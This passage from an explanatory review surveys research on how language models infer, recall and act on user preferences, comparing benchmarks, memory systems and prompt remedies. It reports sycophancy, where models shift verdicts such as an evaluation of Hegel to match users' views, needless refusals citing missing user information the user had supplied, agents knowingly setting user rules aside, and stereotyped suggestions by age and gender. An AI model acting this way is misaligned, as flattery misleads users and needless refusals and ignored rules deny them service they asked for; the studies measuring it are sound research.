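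Spohn and colleagues tried three approaches. Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and puts examples or summaries of their preferences in the prompt. Prompt optimisation converts the user's history into a learned vector that precedes the question, and also trains a small add-on to the model's weights. Routing uses a separate classifier to predict which quality matters most to the user, then adds a plain instruction such as "be persuasive" to the system prompt. The table shows the ratio of users whose answer scored better than the ordinary answer to users whose answer scored worse.

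| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of examples | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval of summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Prompt optimisation | 1.00 | – |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Instruction based on the true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

A ratio of 1.79 means routing won about 64 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. The ratio rose from 1.52 with one prompt per user to 2.21 with four. Routing also needed many training users; with only 500, its ratio was 1.23. Retrieval gained little from extra training users, which suggests the models had trouble extracting a pattern from the examples in their prompts.

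The bottom row gives the ratio when the system prompt contains the correct instruction, so having to infer the instruction lowers the ratio on Qwen from 2.88 to 1.79. Responses written with the correct instruction still lost about a quarter of the decided comparisons. Some questions leave little room for style, and an ordinary answer sometimes has the right style by chance.

Routing did best, but a classifier trained for the purpose inferred the preference, and the language model only carried out the resulting instruction. Routing also still treats users as members of a group, in this case people who write alike, but it learned from data what the group wants. The random table removes true regularities as well as stereotypes. For example, people who write tersely may well prefer terse answers. A method that assumed so would get no credit here, even though it might help Nadia.

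Routing also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a test of age stereotypes, from 92.9 percent to 78.8 percent.

### Fainter and fainter hints

A preference can be more or less implicit. RealPref, a benchmark by Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, expresses the same preferences in four ways. Applied to Nadia's taste for short answers at work, they would look something like this:

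1. She says so directly: "I prefer short answers about work."
2. She mentions it in the middle of a longer conversation about her job.
3. She implies it without any word like "prefer", perhaps with a rhetorical question: "Do I look like I have time for an essay?"
4. She reveals it over several conversations. At first she is happy to read a long answer. Later she describes how one made her miss a payroll deadline, and later still she is pleased with a two-line reply.

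The benchmark has 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Seven models wrote free-form answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded them for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality. Scores were lower when a preference was spread over several conversations than when the user stated it directly. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Most of the other models seldom used the preferences in these answers, so how the user had expressed them made little difference.

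Guo and colleagues also found a reason to distrust multiple-choice tests. When they showed models one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user, scores were close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The same models had scored far above chance when they could compare four options. A model can sometimes spot the right option because it is the odd one out. If a user dislikes seafood, for example, the three wrong options may all be seafood dishes. This might help explain how Qwen3.5 scored 44.6 percent on PersonaMem-v2 without seeing the history.

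Some of the preferences in RealPref never appear in the conversations but can be inferred from others that do. A user who buys cosmetics that are eco-friendly and not tested on animals would probably like eco-friendly cleaning products as well. Models did worse on these than on preferences the user had expressed. Inferring a preference is also more speculative than applying a stated one. RealPref's invented users are consistent in ways that real people often aren't, and a real person might buy such cosmetics without caring whether their cleaning products are eco-friendly.

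### Is the difficulty reasoning or length?

Jiang and colleagues conclude from PersonaMem-v2 that models fail because they reason poorly about the history, not because the history is long. They report that models with strong reasoning, such as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, did best, and that performance did not improve significantly when they cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing the unrelated conversations.

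The individual scores support this only in part. GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5-mini each scored more than four points higher with the shorter history. If each score is based on all 5,000 questions, sampling error would rarely produce a difference of more than about two points. The comparison between models is also mixed. On multiple choice with the long history, o4-mini beat GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, by less than a point. GPT-5-nano came last, although it does reason at length.

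Length mattered more in RealPref, where scores fell steadily as the history grew from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. They fell again when the researchers kept the length at 142,000 but moved much of the irrelevant text to the end, putting the useful remarks further from the question.

In Hayashi and Shin's results, irrelevant text lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 16 points, but the model still got 30 percent of the questions wrong when given only the right passage. The comparison is rough, and flawed questions may account for some of those errors, but misreading the evidence seems to be a bigger problem than irrelevant text, which is roughly what Jiang and colleagues claim.

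Their training experiment is better evidence for the claim. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with only four billion parameters, on 18,000 questions about users who do not appear in the test. After a first stage of imitation, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each question and training made the better ones more likely. The model's multiple-choice score rose from about 30 percent to 53.8 percent, and it scored 56.0 percent on free answers. GPT-5-Chat scored about 46 percent on both.

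Ke and colleagues list a much lower score, 35.6 percent, for what looks like the same model. That figure is probably for a version trained only on free-form answers, which scored 18.2 points lower on multiple choice, according to Jiang and colleagues.

The training added no information about the test users, so their histories must have contained evidence that the untrained model had failed to use. It's less clear how far the skill carries over to real people, because GPT-5 generated both the training material and the test. The model may have learned how GPT-5 tends to hide a preference in an email. GPT-5-Chat, by contrast, had not been trained on questions of this kind.

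In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same small model to write a memory. It read the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. After each chunk it rewrote its notes, which could not exceed 2,048 tokens, and at the end it answered the question from the notes alone:

M_i = f(C_i, M_{i−1}),  ŷ = f(M_T, q)

Here C_i is the current chunk, M_i the notes after reading it, M_T the final notes, q the question and ŷ the answer. This version scored 55.2 percent on multiple choice and 60.7 percent on free answers, slightly better than the version that read the whole history. The notes contain less information than the history, so any gain must come from having the evidence already interpreted or less irrelevant text to read.

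The notes are ordinary text and can include conditions. One set records that the user likes being outdoors in spring but avoids grassy places because of a mild pollen allergy. Prompt-based personalisation can therefore capture some unstated preferences if the model that writes the profile has had suitable training.

Lu and colleagues found something similar with a trained model that writes notes for a different, unmodified model. On multiple choice, the notes led to slightly lower scores than the full history did. On free answers, they led to higher scores, at 0.33 against 0.23 for Qwen3.5 and 0.38 against 0.30 for DeepSeek. When the notes were written without access to the user's question, multiple-choice accuracy with Qwen3.5 fell from 53.7 percent to about 40 percent. An assistant that writes Nadia's profile overnight would also have to work without her question.

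Ke and colleagues trained a system, also built on Qwen3-4B, that compresses the history into 16 learned vectors instead of written notes and places them before the question. It scored 62.9 percent. They compare this with the trained memory's 55.2 percent, but their system wrote free answers, so 60.7 percent is the fairer comparison. Accuracy fell to 51.9 percent with the 128,000-token history, so length was a handicap even for a system trained to find scattered hints.

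Prompting can sometimes improve inference without further training. In RealPref, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences improved the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at 142,000 tokens about as much as retrieving the relevant messages did. The reminder contained no information about the user and did not shorten the history. In those cases, the models were already able to work out the preference but did not do so until reminded.

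## Does a model act on a preference that is already in its context?

A system can infer a preference correctly, place it in the prompt and still give the answer it would have given anybody. Say that inference works 60 percent of the time, retrieval 90 percent and use 70 percent. If the three are independent, all of them work

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38

or about 38 percent of the time. Perfect retrieval would lift the total only to 42 percent, while raising use to 90 percent would lift it to 49. The steps probably aren't independent, since a clear and simple preference is easier both to infer and to apply. In that case the total would be somewhat above 38 percent.

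Nadia sees only the answer, though, so she can't tell whether the assistant wrote six paragraphs about a spreadsheet formula because it never detected her preference, failed to look it up, or had it in the prompt and didn't act on it. A test that scores only the final answer can't distinguish these causes either. Researchers have got around this by giving the model a hint and checking whether the answer improves, or by asking the model separately about the preference.

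### PrefEval and the one-sentence reminder

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, February 2025) presents PrefEval, a benchmark that pairs 1,000 preferences with questions that a generic answer would probably get wrong. For example, someone with a phobia of birds asks for a good interactive pet for a flat, and someone with a peanut allergy asks for authentic restaurants in Thailand.

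Each preference comes in three forms. In the first, the user states it in a single sentence. In the second, the user reveals it by a choice, such as picking the only game on a list without pixel art. In the third, the user brings it up once in a conversation about something else, as when a school librarian planning a reading event mentions needing gluten-free snacks. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat then separate the preference from the question.

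An LLM judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, checked each answer for four errors:

- Unaware violation: the answer breaks the preference and never mentions it.
- Hallucinated preference: the answer cites a preference the user doesn't have and breaks the real one.
- Inconsistency: the answer cites the right preference and breaks it anyway.
- Unhelpful response: the answer breaks nothing but recommends nothing useful either.

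An answer counts as following the preference if it has none of the four. The researchers checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found errors in 5 percent.

The comparison covered five methods, including doing nothing. These scores are for one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, on stated preferences, averaged over 20 topics.

| Method | What it adds | 10 turns (3,000 tokens) | 70 turns (23,000 tokens) | 300 turns (100,000 tokens) |
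|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Reminder | One sentence after the question | 99% | 87% | 55% |
| Self-critique | The model criticises its first answer and rewrites it | 93% | 63% | 22% |
| Worked examples | Five examples of reasoning from a preference to an answer | 79% | 34% | 26% |
| Retrieval | The five earlier exchanges most similar to the question | 92% | 78% | 70% |

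The reminder includes the instruction to "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference" but does not state the preference. It raised Claude from 13 to 99 percent, so the model could already find and apply the preference. In longer conversations, retrieval became more effective than the reminder, which suggests that finding the preference had also become difficult.

The abstract reports accuracy below 10 percent after ten turns for most models, which slightly understates the results for stated preferences. In the paper's tables, six models scored between 9.7 and 17.4 percent without help. The same six scored between 42 and 74 percent on a multiple-choice version of the same length, but that version asked them to select the option that matched the user's preference, so the question itself served as a reminder.

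Zhao and colleagues tried four stronger models on the restaurant questions only, again with stated preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Restaurants were one of the harder topics, and the percentages imply only about 56 questions, so small differences mean little, but large ones are still informative. At 300 turns, the reminder worked well only for o1-preview, the only one of the four models that reasoned at length before answering. Without the reminder, o1-preview's score fell from 50 to 14 percent as the conversation grew. It could evidently still find the preference with the reminder, so the longer conversation made it less likely to look for the preference rather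 than less able to find it.

Implicit preferences were harder to follow than stated ones. With the reminder, the six models in the main study averaged 84 percent after ten turns for stated preferences, 72 percent for those shown by a choice and 65 percent for those mentioned in passing. The order of the last two varied by model. Llama 3 8B scored 67 percent on choices and 57 percent on passing mentions, while Mistral 7B scored 69 and 72 percent. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the differences had disappeared at 300 turns, where all three forms scored about 55 percent.

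Without a reminder or other aid, most failures were unaware violations, in which the response broke the preference without acknowledging it. These became rarer with an aid, but models sometimes cited the right preference and then broke it, or invented one. Claude 3 Sonnet also refused some questions on the grounds that it lacked information about the user, which the user had already supplied.

Unexpectedly, Claude 3 Sonnet followed a stated preference more often when the researchers scattered further preferences on unrelated topics through the conversation. Even a conflicting preference helped. Zhao and colleagues suspect that repeated talk of preferences makes the model attend to all of them. The experiment with conflicts was easy, however, because the preference under test always came after the one it contradicted, so a model could pass by following the latest statement.

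The researchers also trained Mistral 7B on answers it had written with the reminder. On topics not covered in this training, the model then followed preferences without any reminder, and did so more often than the original model did with retrieval. Since the original model could already follow preferences when reminded, much of its failure looks like a habit of answering as it would for any user.

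### Asking what the model knows

*Know It, Act on It* (July 2026) tests directly whether a model has the information, which a reminder shows only indirectly. It uses two prompts for each preference. The first is a plain question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The second asks for something the preference should affect, such as a location and packing list for a spring picnic. The prompts run in separate sessions so that answering the question can't remind the model of the allergy when it plans the picnic.

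The study took 1,000 preferences from PersonaMem-v2 and tested 16 systems. Some received the whole history, which works out at about 30,000 tokens per user, and others used a separate memory. Its main measure is the utilisation rate, the share of recalled preferences that the system also acts on:

utilisation = N(recalled and used) / N(recalled)

For two models that read the whole history, the figures were as follows.

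| How the user expressed the preference | GPT-4o, recalled | GPT-4o, used if recalled | Gemini 3.1 Flash, recalled | Gemini 3.1 Flash, used if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 99.0% | 37.9% | 99.5% | 71.9% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 37.2% | 28.5% | 56.1% | 47.1% |
| Implied it throughout a conversation | 60.7% | 30.0% | 80.9% | 52.2% |

GPT-4o could report nearly every stated preference but did not act on most of them. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the highest overall utilisation rate but acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. Preferences mentioned in passing were the hardest to recall, harder even than those the user only implied. The conversations that implied a preference stayed close to its subject throughout, whereas a preference mentioned in an email that the user wants polished is easy to miss.

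These rates may be slightly too high. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Flash passed the behaviour test on about a quarter of the preferences mentioned in passing that it had failed to recall. It may have used information that it couldn't report when asked, but an answer passes if it beats one written without the history, which can happen by luck. If luck explains most of these passes, it also inflates the utilisation rate.

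Utilisation was worst for health, followed by therapy and emotional matters, which the systems recalled better than any other category. A stated taste for Thai food leads almost automatically to a recommendation, but a model choosing a picnic site for someone with hay fever has to consider what grows there in April. The consequences of failing are also worse with health, for instance when an assistant that knows about a peanut allergy recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

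The researchers traced where the failures arose in one system, Mem0, a memory program that extracts facts from conversations and retrieves them later, here for the small model GPT-4o-mini. In 722 cases, the system passed the recall question but failed the behaviour test. The researchers repeated those requests with the original passage of conversation in the prompt, and then with the preference written out as a sentence.

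- In 31 percent of cases the passage was enough, so the system had failed to retrieve it.
- In 53 percent only the written-out sentence worked, so the model had not understood the passage.
- In 16 percent the model ignored even the sentence.

A system can recall a preference when asked about it and still fail to retrieve it for a task, because a question about allergies resembles a stored note about allergies and a request for a picnic plan does not. Some failures to act on a known preference therefore occur because the preference never reached the prompt. Mem0 recalled 977 of 1,000 stated preferences, and only about 45 of the failures to act on them persisted once the prompt stated the preference plainly. Some of the other cases may have passed by luck on a second attempt, but a short, explicit statement of the preference next to the request seems to work most of the time, even with a weak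 model.

### Real conversations

Invented users tend to give clearer information about themselves than real users do. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 real conversations with chatbots, each between 6 and 249 turns long, and people verified what each one revealed about the user. It scores four tasks separately: extracting facts and preferences, updating them, retrieving the relevant one, and using them in an answer.

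The models did best at retrieval. Given one relevant memory among 1,000 others, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash picked it out about 94 or 95 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 89 percent of the time. The other memories were random, so many of them must have been easy to rule out. The models were weaker at extraction, where the best F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious entries, was 0.67. DeepSeek-v3.2 achieved that score, but it had also drafted the memories that the human annotators verified. Scores for updating reached 0.78.

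Gemini 3 Flash scored 75 percent on following implicit preferences in an ordinary answer, GPT-5.2 scored 70, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 18. Models did much better at obeying explicit constraints from earlier in the conversation, with scores from 79 to 94 percent. The scores for using preferences aren't quite comparable with those for retrieval, because in the use task the model received the raw conversation and had to find and interpret the evidence as well as act on it. The people in these conversations were real, but GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions. The LLM judge agreed fully with both human annotators on 83 percent of the answers in this task.

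Adding a memory system helped in some cases and hurt in others. With GPT-4.1-mini, EverMemOS raised preference following from 50 to 79 percent, while Mem0 lowered it to 41 percent. In *Know It, Act on It*, Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's utilisation rate from 16 to 55 percent. The underlying models differ, and real conversations probably give an extraction program more irrelevant material to store, but neither study tests whether this explains the different results. Memory systems can also make a model apply information where it doesn't belong, for example by treating a role-played character's details as the user's own.

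### What newer models have improved

The later study's test appears to be easier than PrefEval's, because GPT-4o scored 7 percent on PrefEval's restaurant questions and about 38 percent on stated preferences in the later study. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a test than to treat the difference between PrefEval's 7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash's 72 percent as progress.

Models almost always recall a stated preference when asked, at least in contexts of moderate length. GPT-4o already scored 99 percent on recall over 30,000 tokens, and in *BenchPreS* (2026) all ten models recovered every target preference. Models also seem to have become better at finding a preference in a long history, although they still have a limit. In PrefEval, retrieval had overtaken the reminder for Claude 3 Sonnet by the time the history reached 100,000 tokens. When Guo and colleagues repeated both methods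 on GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the reminder did about as well as retrieval at 142,000 tokens but worse at 247,000.

Inference from indirect evidence has also improved, at least in models that reason well. Xiao and colleagues measured the share of verified memories that each model extracted. GPT-4.1-mini extracted 55 percent of those that users had expressed directly and 0.3 percent of those they had expressed indirectly, while DeepSeek-v3.2 extracted 54 and 47 percent.

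Unprompted use has also risen, but it remains well below recall. GPT-4o used 38 percent of the stated preferences it recalled, while Gemini 3.1 Flash used 72 percent. Reminders still help enough that several of the models Guo and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better on preferences they had to extrapolate when given a reminder than on stated preferences without one.

### Preferences that go against a model's habits

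Most of the preferences in these tests concern what to recommend, such as which restaurant or pet, but Nadia's concerns how the assistant answers, and the model already has defaults for that. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 such preferences, including how much the assistant explains and whether it asks before acting. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, worked for simulated users. At each decision point, the model had to select a setting, such as "terse", before writing the reply.

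In one condition, the prompt contained the correct setting and its definition, so the models did not have to infer or retrieve it. They selected it almost every time. For most settings, their replies also followed it, with an LLM judge passing 95 percent of them. The exceptions were five settings: keep answers terse, hide the reasoning, offer few alternatives, and two that require the assistant to ask for missing information in a particular way. With no information about the user, the models selected the right setting in these five cases 33 percent of the time and followed it in their replies 24 percent of the time. When the prompt contained the setting, they selected it 96 percent of the time but followed it only 59 percent of the time.

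The researchers chose these five settings because they had the lowest pass rates, which slightly exaggerates the contrast. The failures still share a pattern. In the first three settings the models said too much, and in the other two they asked too few questions and guessed. One model selected the setting for hiding its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

Nadia would run into this problem because she wants terse answers at work. It doesn't fit Gârbacea's expectation that prompts would handle surface behaviour and fail at deeper reasoning, since length is a very superficial preference. A system could detect her habit, store it, retrieve it for the right question and even identify that she wants brevity, yet still give an answer so long that she has to ask which column it means.

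Coding agents also often fail to follow preferences stated in their prompts. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a user had corrected an agent, for instance by telling it to delete temporary files before finishing. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks and tested six models on them. Without access to the corrections, the agents passed 31.6 percent of the checks. With all the corrections in the prompt as written rules, they passed 55.0 percent, so the rules prevented only about a third of the violations.

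Supplying only the relevant rules gave 54.0 percent compliance, so irrelevant rules didn't cause the failures. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. Others recognised it but treated it as less important than finishing the task. Compliance reached 70.1 percent when each rule came with a description of when it applies and a check on the agent's work during the task. This is a small test by the developers of a product that relies on such checks, but compliance improved without adding any preferences to those already in the agents' prompts.

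In a larger test with simulated users, Zhou and colleagues let each system learn from corrections and then gave it new tasks with no further feedback. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke every applicable preference without memory, 93 percent with Mem0, and 39 percent with the checks. Its task score hardly changed with the checks.

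## What goes wrong when preferences are conditional, uncertain or irrelevant to the question?

A model that acts on preferences more readily will also act on them where they don't apply. If Nadia's assistant uses everything in her profile, it may mention her rye starter when she asks about overtime pay, or keep wheat out of her recipes in July because she gave it up in April.

An instruction such as "use what you know about the user" applies equally to every question, although the right amount of personalisation varies. In effect, the model makes a rough estimate of how relevant a note is and uses the note if the estimate passes a threshold. An instruction that encourages more personalisation lowers the threshold for all questions. Suppose the note about wheat matters to 10 of Nadia's next 100 questions. With an instruction that encourages personalisation, the model might use the note for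 9 of those 10 and for 27 of the other 90. With a more cautious instruction, it might use the note for 6 of the 10 and 9 of the 90. Rewording the instruction therefore makes the model miss fewer relevant notes but use more irrelevant ones, or the reverse. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at estimating relevance.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared three instructions for when models should use personal context. The aggressive one encouraged them to use it whenever possible, the ordinary one asked for it where relevant and appropriate, and the conservative one allowed it only where it would meaningfully improve the answer. Even with the conservative instruction, users only slightly preferred the resulting answers to impersonal ones. The paper concludes that using memory well takes more than a general instruction to be selective.

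### Established, uncertain and revised preferences

The right response also depends on how reliable the preference is. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) distinguish three states. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, as when Nadia has said she wants reasons with her bread recipes. It is uncertain if the evidence is partial or ambiguous, as when she has only hinted at it. It is revised if newer evidence has superseded it, such as when she has lately asked for the recipe alone.

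An assistant can respond with one of five strategies. It can exploit the preference by acting on it directly, elicit missing information with a question, confirm that the preference still holds, hedge by offering several options, or recalibrate by acknowledging that the preference has changed and dropping the old one.

The researchers first asked people which strategy they preferred, using 500 dialogues in five languages with three annotators each. The annotators chose the exploiting answer 90 percent of the time for established preferences, but only 8.5 percent of the time for uncertain preferences and 6 percent for revised ones. They had no clear favourite among the other strategies in those two states, so the researchers accepted elicit, confirm or hedge for uncertain preferences, and anything except exploit for revised ones.

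They then built a test of 25,006 conversational turns with 250 invented users. Its main measure, strategy calibration, is the percentage of answers whose dominant strategy is acceptable for the state. A second measure scores each answer's quality on five criteria, and a third records whether a simulated user would accept the answer. The table gives average strategy calibration for eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

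| State of the preference | Model picks from four answers | Model writes its own answer | Model writes an answer after being told the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 96.4% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 93.1% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 94.0% |

Guessing would score 50 percent in the first column. The models could usually recognise a suitable answer and could carry out a strategy that someone else had chosen. When they chose the strategy themselves, they mostly exploited the old preference. This was the dominant strategy in 59 percent of answers about uncertain preferences and 52 percent of those about revised ones.

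Some of these failures may be scored unfairly, because the labels come from a schedule of changes that the models aren't shown. In the paper's example, a user who normally books three-star hotels says of a reunion weekend that "we might push the boat out a bit. Not decided." In the next session she asks for a reunion checklist. The test counts her preference as revised because the schedule has moved her to four stars, although nothing she says in the example confirms the change. Most cases can't be like this, however, since human annotators picked an acceptable answer 92 percent of the time.

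Using an acceptable strategy also doesn't guarantee that users will accept the answer. When preferences were uncertain, GPT-5.4 used an acceptable strategy more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (62% versus 45%), but simulated users accepted fewer of its answers (52% versus 66%).

### Five attempts to fix it with prompts

Dey and colleagues tried five interventions that don't change the model's weights. The figures are changes in strategy calibration, in percentage points, averaged over the eight models and five languages.

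| Intervention | What the researchers added | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | Definitions of the five strategies and when to use each | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| Preference record | A correct label for the state of each preference | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | An instruction to identify the preference, its state and a strategy before answering | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
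| Few-shot examples | One worked example for each state | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| Best of five | No text; the researchers kept the best-scoring of five answers | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

Few-shot examples gave the largest gain, but they would raise calibration for revised preferences only from 47.9 to 52.6 percent, and they made models worse at handling established ones. Whether they help overall depends on how often established preferences come up. In this test, they came up in only 23 percent of turns, so the examples raised the overall score by about 2.3 points. By the same arithmetic, the examples would lower the score for any user whose preferences were established in more than about 54 percent of turns.

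Dey and colleagues think the prompts made models more cautious in general, so they hedged more even where the user had already settled the matter. This is the threshold effect again. This explanation fits the few-shot results best, because the gains and losses were similar in size. Explicit instructions gained about 3 points and lost less than 1, so they may have slightly improved the models' judgment.

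The most surprising failure is the preference record, which listed each relevant preference with its true state, taken from the test's own labels. Models were instructed to use these states to decide how confidently to act. Even when the record showed that a preference had changed, they behaved almost exactly as they had without it.

Best-of-five sampling suggests that chance doesn't explain the failures on uncertain preferences. If each answer had an independent 37 percent chance of using an acceptable strategy, at least one of five answers would do so about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.63⁵). The actual gain was 0.6 points. Unless the selection went wrong, the models must have used the same strategy almost every time they answered a given conversation.

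In four open models, a simple classifier could identify the state of a preference from the model's internal activity 80.5 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance. But this signal had almost no connection to the one that predicted the model's strategy, and strengthening or removing the preference signal barely changed the answers. Training could partly build the missing connection. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised average calibration in these models from 48.0 to 55.5 percent, and an added reward for matching the internal strategy signal to people's choices raised it to 65.5 percent.

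Nobody tested a prompt that both explained the strategies and labelled the preferences. The explicit instructions did only the first, and the record did only the second. Since models followed a named strategy more than 90 percent of the time, a prompt that read "this preference is uncertain, so ask before acting on it" might do much better. Something other than the answering model would have to write that sentence for each question, much as a separate classifier chose the instruction in Spohn and colleagues' routing method.

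### Do preferences make answers less accurate?

A preference about style shouldn't change whether a model answers a question correctly. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 7,200 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. They paired each question with a relevant preference, such as a liking for concise explanations or for historical context. Their breakage rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the preference but wrongly with it.

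The rate was 5.0 percent for GPT-4.1, 5.6 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 26.3 percent for Mistral 7B. In one case, a model correctly answered that a cat can die only once, but when the prompt included a preference for context and background, it chose "A cat has nine lives" and explained that this was a popular saying.

Breakage counts only the answers that got worse. The paper also reports how much the set of correct answers changed overall, which makes it possible to work out the gains. If b is the breakage rate and v is the proportion of questions answered correctly in either condition that were not answered correctly in both, then the newly correct answers, as a share of the originally correct ones, are

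g = (1 − b) / (1 − v) − 1

For GPT-4.1, b is 0.050 and v is 0.085, so g is about 3.8 percent. With the preference, the model lost 5.0 percent of its correct answers but made up for most of them by getting other questions right. Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.6 percent and gained 4.7 percent, while Mistral 7B lost 26.3 percent and gained about 12.7 percent. Preferences therefore clearly harmed the small model's accuracy, but for the two strong models they mostly changed which questions the model got right.

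Irrelevant preferences also made models more likely to ignore a relevant one. With a relevant preference among five irrelevant ones, such as a dislike of team-building retreats, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of failing to follow the relevant preference rose from 4.4 to 15.9 percent, and Mixtral 8x7B's rose from 12.9 to 35.2 percent. The five irrelevant preferences alone gave Llama a breakage rate of 5.5 percent, almost the same as one relevant preference did. Extra preferences had helped Claude 3 Sonnet in PrefEval, so they don't always have this effect.

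### Irrelevant details, narrower suggestions and flattery

Over-personalisation can spoil an answer without making it false. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for over-personalisation with a framework called PRISK. Each model answered with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both the profile and the memories. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, job, health and emotional state.

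The paper reports that scores on three measures fall by an average of 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 percent when the model is given both a user profile and memory, compared with no user information. These figures are differences in points on scales from 0 to 100, and each scale measures something different.

- Irrelevant personalisation: an LLM judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 for avoiding needless references to the user. The average fell from 99.9 to 54.0 points, which corresponds to a fall from about 5.0 to 3.2 on the judge's scale. It doesn't mean that 46 percent of answers contained an irrelevant detail.
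- Preference narrowing: this is the share of suggestions useful to a given person that the model actually offers. It fell from 81.3 to 39.6 percent.
- Sycophancy: a judge scores how far an answer drifts from a balanced one towards the user's opinion, with higher scores for more balance. The average fell from 86.9 to 25.3.

Claude Haiku 4.5 personalised two answers although neither user had asked for anything personal. It defined GDP correctly, then told a retired police officer that GDP measures an economy much as crime statistics measure a city's safety. It also ended an explanation of balance sheets by advising a tired new parent to consider student counselling.

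The sycophancy was more serious because it changed the substance of the answers. A user who found German idealism deliberately obscure asked for an evaluation of Hegel, and GPT-5.4 wrote that Hegel turning insight into fog was "probably the main point". When the researchers reversed users' stated preferences, 94.8 percent of the tested answers switched to the opposite side, so the verdicts depended on the preferences.

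Narrowing is harder to judge, because a personalised list ought to leave things out, and a person who wants three good ideas may not miss the other ten. Which ideas are left out matters more than how many. When invented users asked about extra sources of income, models steered young people towards surveys and small online tasks and women towards selling crafts, and offered people in poor health fewer options such as consulting. This analysis covers only one question, but the pattern resembles the stereotyped guessing in PersonaMem-v2.

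PRISK's scores for individual models are unreliable. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79 points for avoiding irrelevant details when it had both profile and memory, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16. In a later check of what appears to be the same setting, they scored 20 and 51. The overall decline is more reliable because it appears in both sets of results. Even so, human raters found the answers with irrelevant details slightly more useful than the impersonal ones (3.6 against 3.1 out of 5).

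The profile caused most of the irrelevant personalisation. With memories alone, the average stayed at 95.4. But the profile was always in the prompt, while a program first decided whether a question called for memories at all. Memories may look safer here partly because of this screening.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems and found much larger effects. Its 1,700 questions cover irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition (near-identical answers to different questions). Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent, this time relative to the same model without memory. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises what it knows about the user. The systems kept returning memories even when nothing they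 had stored was relevant. The near-perfect score without memory is unsurprising, since the model had little to over-personalise with. The gap between the two memory systems is better evidence that the design of a memory system affects how much it over-personalises.

### Would a relevance check solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to have the model reason about whether the question requires the profile and memories before answering it. Wang and colleagues tested this on five models. Averaging their results over the models gives the following scores.

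| Measure (higher is better) | No user information | Profile and memory | Profile and memory, with relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | 100 | 53 | 91 |
| Including useful suggestions | 81 | 35 | 43 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 81 | 12 | 40 |

The check removed most of the irrelevant details, so a better prompt can fix that problem. It did much less to reduce narrowing and sycophancy, probably because the information in those cases is relevant. A student's age affects which side jobs are realistic, and a user's view of idealism is relevant to a conversation about Hegel. A model can be right to use the information but still give it too much weight.

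Telling a model to check whether a preference applies also works less well when an irrelevant preference shares a topic with the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. In its main test, all the models were explicitly told to judge whether each memory applied. People correctly ignored irrelevant memories 86 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 percent for GPT-4.1, 12 percent for GPT-5 and 6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper concludes that more capable models do worse, but this holds only among the three larger models, because Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest, scored lowest.

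Its proposed remedy has the model consider why the user worded the request that way. In symbols,

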